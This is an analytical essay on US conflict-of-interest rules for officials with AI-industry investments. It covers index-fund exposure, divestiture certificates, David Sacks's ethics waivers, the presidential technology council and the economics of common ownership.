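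AI-related companies make up nearly half of the S&P 500 by market value. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, the market analyst Bianco (2026) put the share at 48.68% in October, based on 41 companies from a classification by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan: 29 directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Bianco concedes that no such list is perfect. Including utilities helps investors see which stocks depend on the data-center boom, but utilities also sell power to homes and factories.

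Bianco compared this share with the peaks of earlier booms, and only nineteenth-century railroads had a larger one. The comparison somewhat overstates the current boom, because Bianco took a Bank of America chart and replaced its figure for that boom with one for his own broader group of companies. The Business Times' *US tech stocks' market dominance presents new risks* (2026) reported that technology's share of the index was already well above dot-com bubble levels in June.

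Official C, who has $300,000 in an index fund, could now profit from a policy that favors AI, depending on which companies it helps. In the earlier example, cheap electricity raised the value of AI firms by 10% and lowered the value of all other firms by 2%, and C came out ahead if AI made up more than one-sixth of the fund. The first three rows below use Vanguard's June weights, and the last uses Bianco's October figure. In each row, the listed companies rise by 10% and all the others fall by 2%.

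| Companies that gain | Share of the fund | C's result |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia alone | 7.5% | −$3,300 |
| Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron | 12.3% | −$1,600 |
| Those three plus Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta | 27.9% | +$4,000 |
| Bianco's 41 companies | 48.7% | +$11,500 |

If only chipmakers gain, C loses money and has a reason to oppose the policy. If the large cloud companies gain too, C is well past the break-even point. The last row probably overstates this policy's effect, since utilities are unlikely to gain 10% from a policy that gives their biggest customers cheaper power. Still, on the broad count, a 10% gain for AI would leave C worse off only if the rest of the index lost more than about 9.5%. When AI was 5% of a fund, a loss of a little over 0.5% in the rest of the fund was enough to cancel the gain.

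The S&P 500 covers about 80% of the US market's value, so if no company outside the index had anything to do with AI, the AI-related share of a total-market fund would be about 39%. C's gain in the last row would then be about $8,000, still more than a quarter of what Official B makes.

These shares also weaken the rationale for the dollar limits. About $103,000 in an S&P 500 fund includes $50,000 of AI-related companies on Bianco's count, which is the most the sector limit would allow in a fund that held only those companies. And $200,000 in the fund includes $15,000 of Nvidia, the most an official may own directly while working on a matter to which Nvidia is a party. Officials with long careers and ordinary retirement accounts can easily have several times these amounts.

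However, the index fund, unlike the sector fund, also holds the companies that pay for an AI policy. An investor with $103,000 in the index fund gains as much on AI stocks as one with $50,000 in the sector fund, but loses something on the other $53,000. In the electricity example, the gain is $5,000 and the loss is about $1,060, which reduces the motive by about a fifth. If AI made up 5% of the fund, the loss would be nearly four times the gain.

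An S&P 500 fund would fail the 5% and 20% limits that the Office rejected in 1996, because three of its holdings exceed 5%. It would probably still pass the test from the 1995 proposal, because the 1940 law leaves a quarter of a fund's assets free of the limits and the three largest holdings came to 19.9% in June. But if Microsoft rose from 4.3% to just over 5% and those three stayed where they were, the holdings above 5% would total about 25%.

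Vanguard (2026) warns in the prospectus of its 500 Index Fund that the fund may become nondiversified under the Investment Company Act of 1940 solely because it tracks its index. The fund will not concentrate in one industry unless that is necessary to match the index. Even if it became nondiversified under that law, the Office of Government Ethics would probably still treat it as diversified. If one industry came to make up 60% of the S&P 500, the manager's stated policy would still be to follow the index, not to concentrate in that industry.

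Following an index can also increase the exposure over time. If AI-related firms start at 48.7% of the fund, and then rise by 10% while the rest falls by 2%, their share grows to about 51.6%. The official then has more at stake in decisions about AI without having bought anything.

### Selling a conflict and buying a fund

Officials who must sell a holding because of a conflict can face a large tax bill. Suppose Official A paid $60,000 for shares in an AI firm that are now worth $300,000. Selling them would produce a $240,000 gain and, at the top federal rate of 23.8%, a tax of about $57,000. A might reasonably resent paying that to take a government job.

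A certificate of divestiture lets A sell the shares and defer the capital gains tax by reinvesting the money within 60 days. The new investment keeps the old purchase price of $60,000 for tax purposes, so the tax comes due only when A sells that investment.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, A can reinvest only in US government securities and diversified funds, including exchange-traded funds, except any that A's agency forbids its staff to hold. "Diversified" has the same meaning here as in the conflict exemption.

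If A chooses an S&P 500 fund, about $146,000 of the $300,000 goes back into AI-related companies. A no longer has a reason to favor one AI firm over another. But A would still gain about $11,500 from the electricity policy, compared with $30,000 before, so the sale removes a little over 60% of A's financial motive to support the policy. The sale also removes the legal conflict entirely, so A can help write industry-wide rules that were off limits before.

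A technology fund would leave A with even more of the motive. If nine-tenths of the fund's money were in companies that gain from the policy, A would make $26,400, almost as much as from the original shares. Such a fund would count as diversified under the handout's list, so A could buy it with the proceeds and still put off the tax.

An official can regain exposure through an exempt fund to the same companies they had to sell. Someone who sold Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, as Burgum promised to do, and put the money into an S&P 500 fund at the June 2026 weights would have put $18.60 of every $100 back into those four companies.

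An earlier test for certificates of divestiture, in the Office of Government Ethics' *Meaning of "Diversified" for Purposes of Exemption and Certificates of Divestiture* (2003), required that a fund have no "objective or practice" of investing in particular or limited sectors. An adviser who took the word "practice" seriously could have looked at what a fund bought, and might have rejected one with most of its money in AI. The present definition refers only to stated policy.

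Officials don't have to reinvest in stocks. Treasury securities also qualify, and an official who wanted no financial stake in the AI industry could buy them. But someone who expects to work for another twenty years would give up a lot of expected return by doing so, and buying an index fund brings the same tax deferral and the same freedom to take part in government matters.

### The case for the exemption

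Without the exemption, the government would struggle to staff any office that deals with AI. Federal employees save for retirement through the Thrift Savings Plan, which offers a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In 1996 one agency argued that the plan had too many participants for any matter about it to count as a particular matter. The Office of Government Ethics disagreed and called the participants a discrete and identifiable class, but it exempted the plan's underlying holdings anyway. If that exemption disappeared, many employees would have to sell part of their retirement savings before working on an AI testing rule, which would leave the rule to people who had saved little or avoided stocks.

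A numerical test also raises a question of fairness. Section 208 is a criminal statute, and an employee could start violating it overnight just because Nvidia's share price rose. The Office wanted rules that ordinary employees could apply without asking an ethics official, and few rules are simpler than checking a prospectus for a stated policy.

The 1996 complaint about constant recalculation is now weaker for index funds, because their weights are public and change little from week to week. The Office could do the arithmetic once a quarter and publish the result, so that no employee would have to. But if it found that an S&P 500 fund was too concentrated in AI, it would still have to choose between disqualifying a large part of the workforce and granting an exemption for the same reason it does now.

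The argument for excluding broad policy from conflict rules also applies to funds, because an official with an index fund gains in much the same way as millions of other savers.

These arguments support exempting broad index funds and retirement plans, but they give little support for exempting the technology funds that the handout puts in the same column. Public servants can save for retirement without a technology fund, and an employee can recognize one by its name as easily as a software fund.

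## Waivers and advisory posts: David Sacks and the president's technology council

An official whose holdings are too large for any exemption can sell them, stay out of matters that affect them or ask for a waiver. The best-known recent waivers went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. He remained a partner in an investment firm with stakes in hundreds of technology companies.

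### Two kinds of waiver

Any official covered by Section 208 can ask for an ordinary waiver under subsection (b)(1). The official must fully disclose the financial interest to whoever is responsible for the appointment. That person must then determine in writing, before the official takes part in the matter, that the interest is too small to be likely to compromise the official's work for the government.

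The Code of Federal Regulations lists factors for an agency to consider when deciding whether to grant a waiver, including the dollar value of the interest, its value compared with the official's other assets, the importance of the official's role and the sensitivity of the matter. The list sets no maximum value and assigns no weights, so an agency can base a waiver mainly on whichever factor favors granting it. The agency is supposed to consult the Office of Government Ethics where practicable, but it makes the decision itself.

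A committee waiver, under subsection (b)(3), is available only to special government employees who serve on advisory committees. The appointing official reviews the member's financial disclosure report and certifies that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest. The interest doesn't have to be small, so a member who owned a billion dollars of stock in the industry under discussion could still qualify if the need for their services were great enough.

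The looser test has a reasonable basis. Committee members only advise, they usually serve only a few days a year, and the people who know most about an industry tend to own part of it. This last reason applies especially in AI, where the companies that build the most capable models pay their senior staff largely in shares.

Committee members also have an exemption that needs no individual paperwork. They may work on a matter of general applicability that affects their outside employer, as long as the matter has no special or distinct effect on the employer except as part of a class. The regulation's example is a chemist at a drug company developing an AIDS vaccine. The chemist may help a committee recommend standards for AIDS vaccine trials, because the standards would affect every organization developing such a vaccine.

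This exemption does not cover shares. If the chemist also owned a large block of the company's stock, the stock would still be disqualifying.

| Route | Who can use it | Condition | Does it cover the person's own shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary waiver | Any official under Section 208 | The interest is too small to affect the official's integrity | Yes |
| Committee waiver | Special government employees on advisory committees | The need for the person outweighs the potential conflict | Yes |
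| Employment exemption | Special government employees on advisory committees | The matter is industry-wide and affects the employer only as part of a class | No |

Suppose Official A works at the AI firm X, owns $300,000 of its shares, and joins a committee advising on a testing rule for AI developers. A's job doesn't prevent A from taking part, but the shares are far above the $25,000 limit for one company, so A needs a committee waiver. A colleague at X who is paid only in cash could take part without one.

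### What the crypto waiver covered

Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and remained a general partner while he worked at the White House. As a special government employee, he could keep taking pay from Craft for time he spent on government work, which the law forbids regular employees to do. His temporary status did not loosen Section 208's restrictions. Because he was a general partner, Craft's stakes could disqualify him just as his own could.

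The White House counsel, David Warrington, issued the crypto waiver on March 5, 2025. According to the memo, Sacks and his firm had sold Bitcoin, Ether and Solana; shares in the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood; a fund that tracks ten cryptocurrencies; stakes in private crypto companies; and interests in venture funds such as Multicoin Capital (Dolor 2025, *David Sacks and Craft Ventures Sell $200,000,000 Worth of Crypto-Related Investments*).

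In May 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Office of Government Ethics about the waiver (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). According to her letter, the sales came to more than $200 million, of which at least $85 million was Sacks's own. Through Craft, he kept shares in private crypto-related companies that he could not easily sell. These shares made up less than 3.8% of his total investment assets. He also kept interests in an exchange fund that tracks the S&P 500 and in a venture investing platform, both of which held digital assets or might hold them later.

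Three sales were still under way on March 5. The White House expected the price of one, involving funds run by the venture firm Sequoia, to become fixed. That would remove Sacks's financial motive in that sale even before he received the money, because policy could no longer change what he got from it.

Three days before the waiver, the president had announced a government reserve of five cryptocurrencies, and their prices soared before falling back. Warren pointed out in her March 6 letter to Sacks, also published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), that these five were the largest holdings of the index fund run by Bitwise, a company in which Craft had invested. Sacks said he had sold all his own cryptocurrency before the administration began, and Craft's website was changed on March 4 to show that it had left Bitwise in January. If those dates are right, neither gained from the surge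 through those holdings, and the sales removed what would otherwise have been a large motive.

The waiver may also have come too late. Officials must get a waiver before they take part in a matter that requires one, and Sacks had chaired the president's working group on digital assets since January 23, six weeks before he received his. Whether he needed one earlier depends on whether the group's early work included a particular matter that directly affected the stakes he kept.

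The waiver allowed Sacks to take part in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. It covered industry-wide rules but not matters such as an enforcement case against one crypto exchange. That limit does little to address the conflict of interest created by a sector-wide stake, because such a stake gains most from industry-wide rules.

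The White House also gave temporary service as a reason for leniency. In September 2025 eight members of Congress questioned whether Sacks's service was still temporary, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2025). The administration was then on its 167th business day, and the limit for temporary service is 130 days a year. Craft said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only the days on which he did government work. That count was never public. A short term in office does not reduce the financial gain, because share prices continue to reflect a policy after the person who shaped it has left, and a partner who returns to an investment firm can still profit.

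### The AI waiver and the 449 holdings

On June 13, 2025, the White House posted a memo online that said Sacks was selling his holdings in AI developers and large cloud companies, such as xAI and Meta (Axios, 2025). This is probably the same AI memo, dated March 31, that is mentioned in emails the government later released. Sacks's lawyers said in a letter that he received two ethics letters, one on AI and one on crypto, so a separate March memo would have made three (The Block, *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of interest claims*, 2025).

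In that case the White House took more than ten weeks to publish the memo. The signing date matters more, because it determines whether Sacks had an AI waiver in May 2025. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a group that criticizes corporate influence in government, reports that he negotiated a deal that month letting the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 AI chips from American companies. Sacks's lawyers say the New York Times wrongly suggested that he had gone without an AI waiver for a period. Even if it was signed in March, he had none for the administration's first ten weeks, though he needed one only if he worked on a particular matter that affected his AI holdings.

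Even if the AI waiver dates from March, it might not have covered the chip deal. The deal had identifiable buyers and sellers, so a waiver limited to general matters, as the crypto waiver was, would not have applied. In that case, Sacks could take part only if the deal had no direct effect on anything he or Craft still owned, beyond what an exemption allowed.

The New York Times counted the remaining holdings in an investigation published on November 30, 2025. According to Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work for the Federal Government*, the Times found that Sacks and Craft had 708 technology investments, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The Times also found 438 investments in companies that the filings classed as software or hardware but that promoted themselves as AI businesses or had AI in their names. The San Francisco news site SFist (2025) adds that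 they kept 20 crypto investments.

Gizmodo treats the 438 as additional to the 449, but the two groups add up to 887, so if all of them belong to the 708, at least 179 companies must be in both. Most likely, the 438 are nearly all of the 449, which would leave only 11 AI companies that the filings identified as such.

An ethics lawyer who added up only the holdings labeled "AI" would find a much smaller stake than one who read the companies' websites. The narrower count is defensible in part because almost every startup now sells itself as an AI company, as Gizmodo concedes, and a firm that adds a chatbot to its payroll software may gain little from cheap computing. But an official could not fairly rely on the "software" label for a company whose main product is an AI model. A useful filing would estimate how much of each company's value depends on AI policy instead of giving it a one-word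 category.

The count also doesn't show how much the 449 stakes are worth. The total could be a few million dollars or several hundred million, and a handful of successful companies usually accounts for most of a venture fund's value.

One of the holdings is Anduril, which makes military equipment. Sacks co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for the Defense Department to use AI more widely. In September 2025 Anduril announced a $159 million Pentagon award to design prototypes of AI-assisted night vision gear. An Anduril spokesperson told the Times that the company began talking to the Army before the plan came out, and Sacks's lawyers deny that he influenced any procurement decision. Even if both are right, the plan could have raised the value of Anduril and every other company that sells AI to the military by making future contracts more likely.

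### A small share of a large fortune

The White House accepted that Sacks could affect the value of his own crypto investments. It granted the waiver because they were a small part of his investment assets, under 3.8%. In *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, Shontell (2025), the editor-in-chief of Fortune, puts Sacks's net worth at an estimated $2 billion. If his investment assets came to that much, his crypto investments would be worth less than $76 million. This is a rough upper limit, since his investment assets may be worth less than $2 billion.

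A policy that raised the value of those holdings by 10% would then earn him up to $7.6 million. The same policy would earn $6,000 for a deputy on his staff with $400,000 in total assets, including $60,000 spread over listed crypto companies. Measured by share of wealth, the deputy would have the more serious conflict, because crypto would make up 15% of the deputy's assets, about four times Sacks's share. The deputy's stake would also exceed the $50,000 limit for industry-wide matters.

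That result is more reasonable than it looks, because the statute is about whether an interest would affect the official's integrity, and a sum that would change one person's life may hardly matter to another. Shontell argues along these lines that someone with Sacks's net worth is unlikely to have gone to Washington mainly for personal gain.

The share of an official's portfolio in the sector also helps determine, through the break-even formula, whether the official gains from a policy. With 3.8% in crypto, Sacks would lose from a policy that raised crypto by 10% if it lowered the rest of his portfolio by more than about 0.4%. Someone with everything in crypto would gain from the same policy because they would have no other holdings to lose value.

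But this restraint works only if a bad law would also hurt the rest of the portfolio. Much of Sacks's remaining money appears to be in technology companies, while a bad crypto law would mostly hurt depositors, small investors and taxpayers. His S&P 500 fund would lose something in a banking crisis, but his software startups might not lose much from a law that left buyers of digital coins unprotected.

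A second weakness is that the share depends on how finely the White House divides the industries. An official with $100 million spread equally over 25 industries would have 4% of the total in each. Separate waivers for each industry would let the official work on rules for all 25 without the White House finding a substantial interest. Sacks received one waiver for crypto and another for AI, and some companies, such as a crypto exchange that uses AI to detect fraud, could fall under either.

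The current value of a holding can also understate what a venture capitalist stands to gain. The partners who manage a venture fund usually receive about a fifth of its profits on top of any return on their own money. Suppose investors put $100 million into a fund whose companies are now worth $100 million. The partners' claim on the profits would be worth nothing if the fund sold everything today, but $10 million if a favorable policy first raised the companies' value by 50%. If the companies' value fell by half, the partners would lose nothing on the claim. In a waiver based on today's value, this interest would count as zero.

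Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks's waivers were "sham ethics waivers" without rigorous, objective analysis, and compared them to a pardon in advance (Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, 2025). The comparison is inexact, because conduct within a valid waiver is not a crime, and a waiver protects only someone who has made a full disclosure. Her complaint about the analysis is harder to answer, because a percentage of an undisclosed total is hard to check, and Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public in May 2025, according to Warren's letter.

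The share of an official's wealth is useful as one factor among several, and the regulations list it with the dollar value of the interest and the importance of the official's role. Sacks's case for a waiver was weak on the other two factors, because he could have gained millions of dollars and was the president's main adviser on the subject.

### Sacks's defense

In a long response, Sacks called the Times article a "nothing burger" and said that its five reporters had spent months moving from one accusation to the next as he disproved each one. The Times said it remained confident in its reporting. Liz Huston, a White House spokesperson, called him "an invaluable asset" to the president's agenda.

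His first substantive reply is that government service has cost him money. He said on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of positions in promising companies "at a substantial cost to my net worth". This deserves some weight, because someone who wanted only to profit from the job would have tried to keep more, and he has given up gains if those companies have since risen in value. But the sales do not change what he earns on the holdings he kept. On the rough figures above, he sold at least $85 million of crypto-related assets and kept up to $76 million, so the sales may have removed only about half of his stake in crypto policy.

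Sacks also says that the Office of Government Ethics approved his waivers and found no conflicts in his firm's investments. His lawyers say that he "complied with all steps" the Office found necessary and that it raised no concerns. The crypto waiver records only that the White House consulted the Office, as the rules require, and notes that the decision belongs to the agency, which here was the White House itself. The president had fired the Office's Senate-confirmed director about a month earlier. Warren asked the Office whether it had recommended for or against the waiver. A favorable recommendation would strengthen Sacks's case considerably, and the Office or the White House could publish it.

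Sacks told Shontell that private-sector work gives people experience that academics and think-tank staff lack, and that Washington suffers without it. Shontell accepts that Sacks and his friends will naturally benefit if he does the job well, and thinks this is probably worth it to get someone competent. The argument supports hiring investors to give technical advice, but it is a weaker reason to let them keep their investments, because Sacks would have known just as much about AI after selling all of his. However, selling illiquid startup shares at short notice can be very costly, and some good candidates would refuse the job if they had to do so.

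His lawyers also deny that he advanced the interests of specific companies. The best test of that denial is BitGo, a crypto company in Craft's portfolio. In 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital coins meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Sacks supported the law, and SFist calls it a boon for BitGo, which was then planning to go public. His lawyers say the law gave BitGo no specific benefit.

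The payoff rule shows how much this reply concedes. The change in a company's value can be split into two parts, i for the change that the whole industry shares and c for any extra change that is special to the company. An investor with an amount a in the company then gains

gain = a × (i + c).

"No specific benefit" means that c, the company-specific gain, is zero, but it doesn't rule out i, the industry-wide gain. If Craft's stake in BitGo were worth $50 million, a made-up figure, and the law raised the value of every company in the business by 10%, Craft would gain $5 million without any favoritism. If BitGo also got a special advantage worth 1%, Craft would gain another $500,000, which is the only part the reply rules out.

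The reply is even weaker for an investor with stakes in 20 crypto companies, whose special gains and losses tend to cancel, as Official B's did. The denial therefore covers very little of what a sector-wide investor would gain from bending a rule, though it covers most of what a single-company owner would gain.

BitGo may not have gained from the law, because clear federal rules can draw large banks into a business that smaller firms had to themselves. Then c would be negative for BitGo and could cancel the industry-wide gain. That would be a good defense, but it would require an estimate of the law's effect on BitGo's value. The Revolving Door Project reports that Craft left its BitGo investment in 2026, so Craft at least knows what the stake was worth after the law passed.

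The reply does not settle the legal question either, because it was the waiver that made Sacks's work on industry-wide rules lawful. The closest legal counterpart to "no specific benefit" is the employment exemption for committee members, which does not cover shares.

Sacks's remarks about a possible AI bailout illustrate the difference between i and c. In November 2025 he wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. Weeks later he wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". Both positions suit an investor with small stakes across the whole sector, who can tolerate one company's failure but not a general fall. Many economists with no AI shares would say the same, so the remarks are poor evidence of motive. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist,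 feared that Sacks and his allies would seek a rescue anyway, but told NPR that he worried more about Sacks's judgment than his conflicts.

### The president's technology council

In March 2026 Sacks gave up the AI and crypto post and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of mostly outside experts who write reports and recommendations for the president. Warren had addressed him as the council's chair a year earlier. AIChief, a site that covers the AI industry, reports that he described the role as purely advisory and said he could now make recommendations on technology beyond AI.

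The conflict law still applies to advisers, but as a council member Sacks could qualify for a committee waiver, which can be granted even if his financial interests are large.

Sacks still had influence after his title ended. By June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described him as stepping back from day-to-day involvement while power moved to a broader group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. But in September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser on AI.

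The other co-chair is Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. According to the Revolving Door Project, 12 of the council's 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in AI companies or projects. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen. Sacks helped to shape the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, and Andreessen's firm lobbied for it.

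People appointed to a government committee for their own expertise are normally special government employees, so Section 208 applies to them. It does not apply to "representatives", who speak for an outside group such as a trade association. A council of individually chosen executives fits the expert category much better.

If the members are special government employees, the rules treat their jobs and their shares differently. If the council recommended looser limits on exports of AI chips, Huang's job at Nvidia would not disqualify him as long as the change affected Nvidia only as one chipmaker among several. Whether it would is debatable, given Nvidia's lead in the market. His Nvidia shares would still disqualify him without a committee waiver. The employment exemption would help Andreessen little, because his main interest is in the companies his firm owns. Neither man would need a waiver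 for a report on how to train more scientists, because that is broad policy.

When the council takes up a particular matter that directly affects AI companies, most members need a waiver or must recuse themselves. The White House can avoid this by limiting the council to broad policy, but broader recommendations can affect more of a sector-wide portfolio.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, the main law on such groups, also requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view. Balance among companies does some good when each member has a stake in a single company. If Huang proposed a rule that would hurt rival chipmakers, members whose companies buy chips would have reason to object because they would pay higher prices. But balance among companies does nothing about proposals that help them all. Zuckerberg and Brin compete for advertising, and both buy chips from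 Huang, but all three would probably gain from faster permits for data centers. On such questions, a council of rivals has much the same financial interest as one investor who owns shares in every company. A member who spoke for electricity customers would add more balance than another technology executive.

Sacks's firm also has links to political spending. When the pro-AI group Innovation Council Action entered the field, a rival group had already reported raising $50 million, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found that the promised money had not appeared in the primaries, where two other AI groups spent more than $22 million and $13 million. A spokesperson for Innovation Council Action said that reporting on its spending and structure remained accurate.

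In November 2026, *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reported on a Utah company filing that names the group's three directors. Two are Mark Woolway, president of Craft Ventures, and Brian Murray, its chief operating officer. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a fundraising consultant close to Vice President Vance.

The filing doesn't show that Sacks directs the group or pays for it. Still, people at his firm can now press for a lighter approach to AI through elections while he recommends policy to the president, and all of them may gain if AI companies rise in value. Section 208 doesn't cover his colleagues' election activity because it applies only to officials' work on government matters. The group's financial interests would count as Sacks's if he were a director, but his colleagues' board seats don't have that effect.

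## Common ownership: what happens when rivals share owners

An investor with stakes across a whole industry, like David Sacks, has little reason to favor one company over another but does have a reason to want them all to compete less fiercely. Economists have studied this motive in large shareholders since the early 1980s. They use the term common ownership for cases where the same investors hold shares in competing firms.

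Ederer and Tecu (2025), in *Common Ownership*, review the research for antitrust lawyers. Isabel Tecu co-wrote the best-known study of airlines and Florian Ederer the main study of managers' pay, but they also report their critics' results. They trace the idea that shared ownership can weaken competition to Rubinstein and Yaari, who observed in 1983 that the owners of two competing firms might buy shares in each other's firms and so reach monopoly profits. In 1984 Julio Rotemberg pointed out that competition can weaken even if the owners aren't seeking a monopoly. Investors who dislike risk spread their money over many firms, and managers who serve them faithfully will then hold back from taking each other's customers.

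### How much a rival's profit counts

The theory assumes that a manager maximizes the income that the firm's shareholders get from everything they own, and that shareholders with more control count for more. Suppose two AI firms, X and Y, have two investors between them. Investor P owns 80% of X and 20% of Y, Investor Q owns 20% of X and 80% of Y, and each share carries one vote. Their incomes are

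P's income = 0.8 × X's profit + 0.2 × Y's profit

Q's income = 0.2 × X's profit + 0.8 × Y's profit

X's manager multiplies P's income by 0.8 and Q's by 0.2, their shares of the votes in X, and adds the results. The total is 0.68 × X's profit + 0.32 × Y's profit. Dividing everything by 0.68 changes none of the manager's choices, so the manager in effect maximizes

X's profit + 0.47 × Y's profit.

The 0.47 is the profit weight, or how much X's manager values a dollar of Y's profit relative to a dollar of X's own. For any number of investors, the formula is

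profit weight = Σ (v × y) / Σ (v × x)

where v is an investor's share of control over X, x and y are the fractions of X and Y that the investor owns, and Σ means adding up over all of X's investors.

Suppose a price cut would raise X's profit by $10 million and reduce Y's by $25 million. A manager who gave Y's profit no weight would make the cut. X's manager, who gives it a weight of 0.47, would not, because 0.47 × $25 million is about $11.8 million, which is more than X gains. The decision requires no communication between the firms. The weight would be zero if P owned all of X and Q owned all of Y, and one if each owned half of both firms, in which case X's manager would treat Y like another division of X.

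The formula gives large investors disproportionate influence. Suppose three index funds each own 7% of both firms, and 7,900 small investors each own 0.01% of X and nothing of Y. The small investors hold 79% of X and all want it to compete hard, yet the profit weight is 0.99. The formula multiplies each investor's votes by the money they have at stake, so a holding 700 times larger counts 490,000 times as much.

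This explains why the growth of index funds has raised the calculated weights so much. *Common Ownership in America* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) calculates them for every pair of firms in the S&P 500 from 1980 to 2017. The average rose from just over 0.2 to almost 0.7, mainly because of indexing and diversification. These pairs include firms that do not compete, so the figures show how much influence shared owners could have rather than how much competition has fallen.

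The weight a manager puts on another firm's profit can also exceed one. If a fund owns 5% of X and 10% of Y, and all the other investors are tiny, X's manager should value a dollar of Y's profit almost twice as much as a dollar of X's own, and would be willing to give Y money. Finance scholars call this tunneling, which means moving value out of one company to benefit a shareholder's other holdings. Taken literally, the theory implies that more than 10% of S&P 500 firms were tunneling by 2017. *Common Ownership in America* calls such predictions "unrealistically strong" and concludes that the standard account of how shareholders control companies is missing something.

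### From profit weights to market concentration

Antitrust agencies measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in percent. Two equal firms score 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. In 2000 Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop extended the index to partial ownership. Their modified index, the MHHI, follows from the profit weight under Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the market then sets the price.

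If X sells one more unit, the price falls slightly for everyone. A manager with no interest in Y counts only the loss on X's own sales, but a manager with a profit weight also counts part of the loss on Y's. X therefore stops expanding earlier, at the point where

(price − X's cost) / price = (X's market share + profit weight × Y's market share) / e.

Here the market shares are fractions, the cost is that of one more unit, and e is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The left side is X's profit margin. Averaging the margins of X and Y, with each firm counted in proportion to its market share, gives

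average margin = (sX² + sY² + 2 × profit weight × sX × sY) / e

where sX and sY are the two market shares. The first two terms are the ordinary index, and the third is what common ownership adds. With more firms, each pair adds its own term in the same way.

X and Y each have half the market, so with a weight of 0.47 the modified index is 5,000 + 2 × 0.47 × 50 × 50, or about 7,350. If e is 2, the average margin rises from 25% to about 37%, roughly halfway to a monopoly's 50%.

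### Airline fares and the critics

*Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2014; published in the Journal of Finance in 2018) was the first paper to test the theory on prices. It tracked fares on individual US airline routes from quarter to quarter as the shareholdings of the airlines serving each route changed, and found that fares rose when common ownership on a route increased. On the average route in 2014, common ownership added about 2,000 points to the concentration index, ten times the increase that then made a merger in a concentrated market presumptively illegal.

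Comparing a route with itself over time removes lasting differences such as distance, but fares could still have influenced who owned the airlines. Azar and colleagues therefore also tested the relationship using only the ownership changes caused by a merger between two large asset managers. The merger had nothing to do with fares on any particular route, and the relationship still held.

The most serious objection is that the MHHI is calculated partly from market shares, which themselves depend partly on prices. Suppose X cuts its fares and its share of a route rises from 50% to 60%. The common-ownership part of the index falls from about 2,350 to about 2,260, even though no stock has changed hands. A researcher would see lower fares alongside a lower common-ownership figure and could easily conclude that the second caused the first. Ederer and Tecu accept that the original study only partly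 addressed this problem.

Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone argue in their 2022 paper, *Common ownership does not have anticompetitive effects in the airline industry*, that this feedback can account for the whole result. Kennedy and colleagues, including O'Brien, one of the inventors of the modified index, argued the same in a 2017 paper. Both groups also criticized how Azar and colleagues had cleaned and modeled their data. Azar and colleagues published two responses, one to an early version of the Dennis paper. Ederer and Tecu note that the final version omits several of the early version's claims.

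Later researchers mostly avoided the index. Park and Seo (2019) modeled how airlines set fares and got results consistent with the original ones. Azar and Ribeiro (2022) also found an effect, but a much smaller one than full profit weights would imply. Ruiz-Pérez (2019) found that airlines followed their owners' profit weights when deciding which routes to enter but considered only their own profits when setting fares. Based on these studies, common ownership probably has some effect on airlines, but the full theory seems too strong.

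The effect may also depend on what else the owners hold. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, by José Azar and Xavier Vives, found that shared ownership within the airline industry was associated with higher fares, and shared ownership across industries with lower fares. Fares were also lower where the shared owners were BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three big index-fund managers, and higher where they were other shareholders. In the paper's model, more output in one industry can benefit the others, and an investor who owns all of them takes that benefit into account. Official B, who owns only AI firms, and Official C, who owns the whole market, differ in a similar way.

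### Cereal, banks and generic drugs

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson estimated how shoppers for ready-to-eat cereal respond to prices, then tested which assumption about managers best explained the prices that cereal makers charged. The assumption that managers cared only about their own firm's profit fit better than the assumption that they applied the full profit weights. But they could not rule out that managers put a smaller, positive weight on the profits of rivals with the same owners.

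Results elsewhere are mixed. One study of US banks found lower interest on deposits where common ownership was higher, while Grundl and Gramlich, in a Federal Reserve working paper, found no significant relationship. Newham and colleagues found that after a drug's legal protection ended, generic manufacturers were less likely to enter its market if they shared owners with the brand-name company. A new entrant can cost the incumbent a lot of profit, so a common owner has most to lose from competition in these markets.

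Ederer and Pellegrino estimated that, under their main assumptions, the share of the whole economy's surplus lost to common ownership grew about ninefold between 1995 and 2021. Under several alternative assumptions about shareholder influence, their estimates of the 2021 loss ranged from 3.5% to 13.2% of the surplus. These estimates are based on the assumption that managers act on profit weights, which is the point in dispute in the cereal and airline studies.

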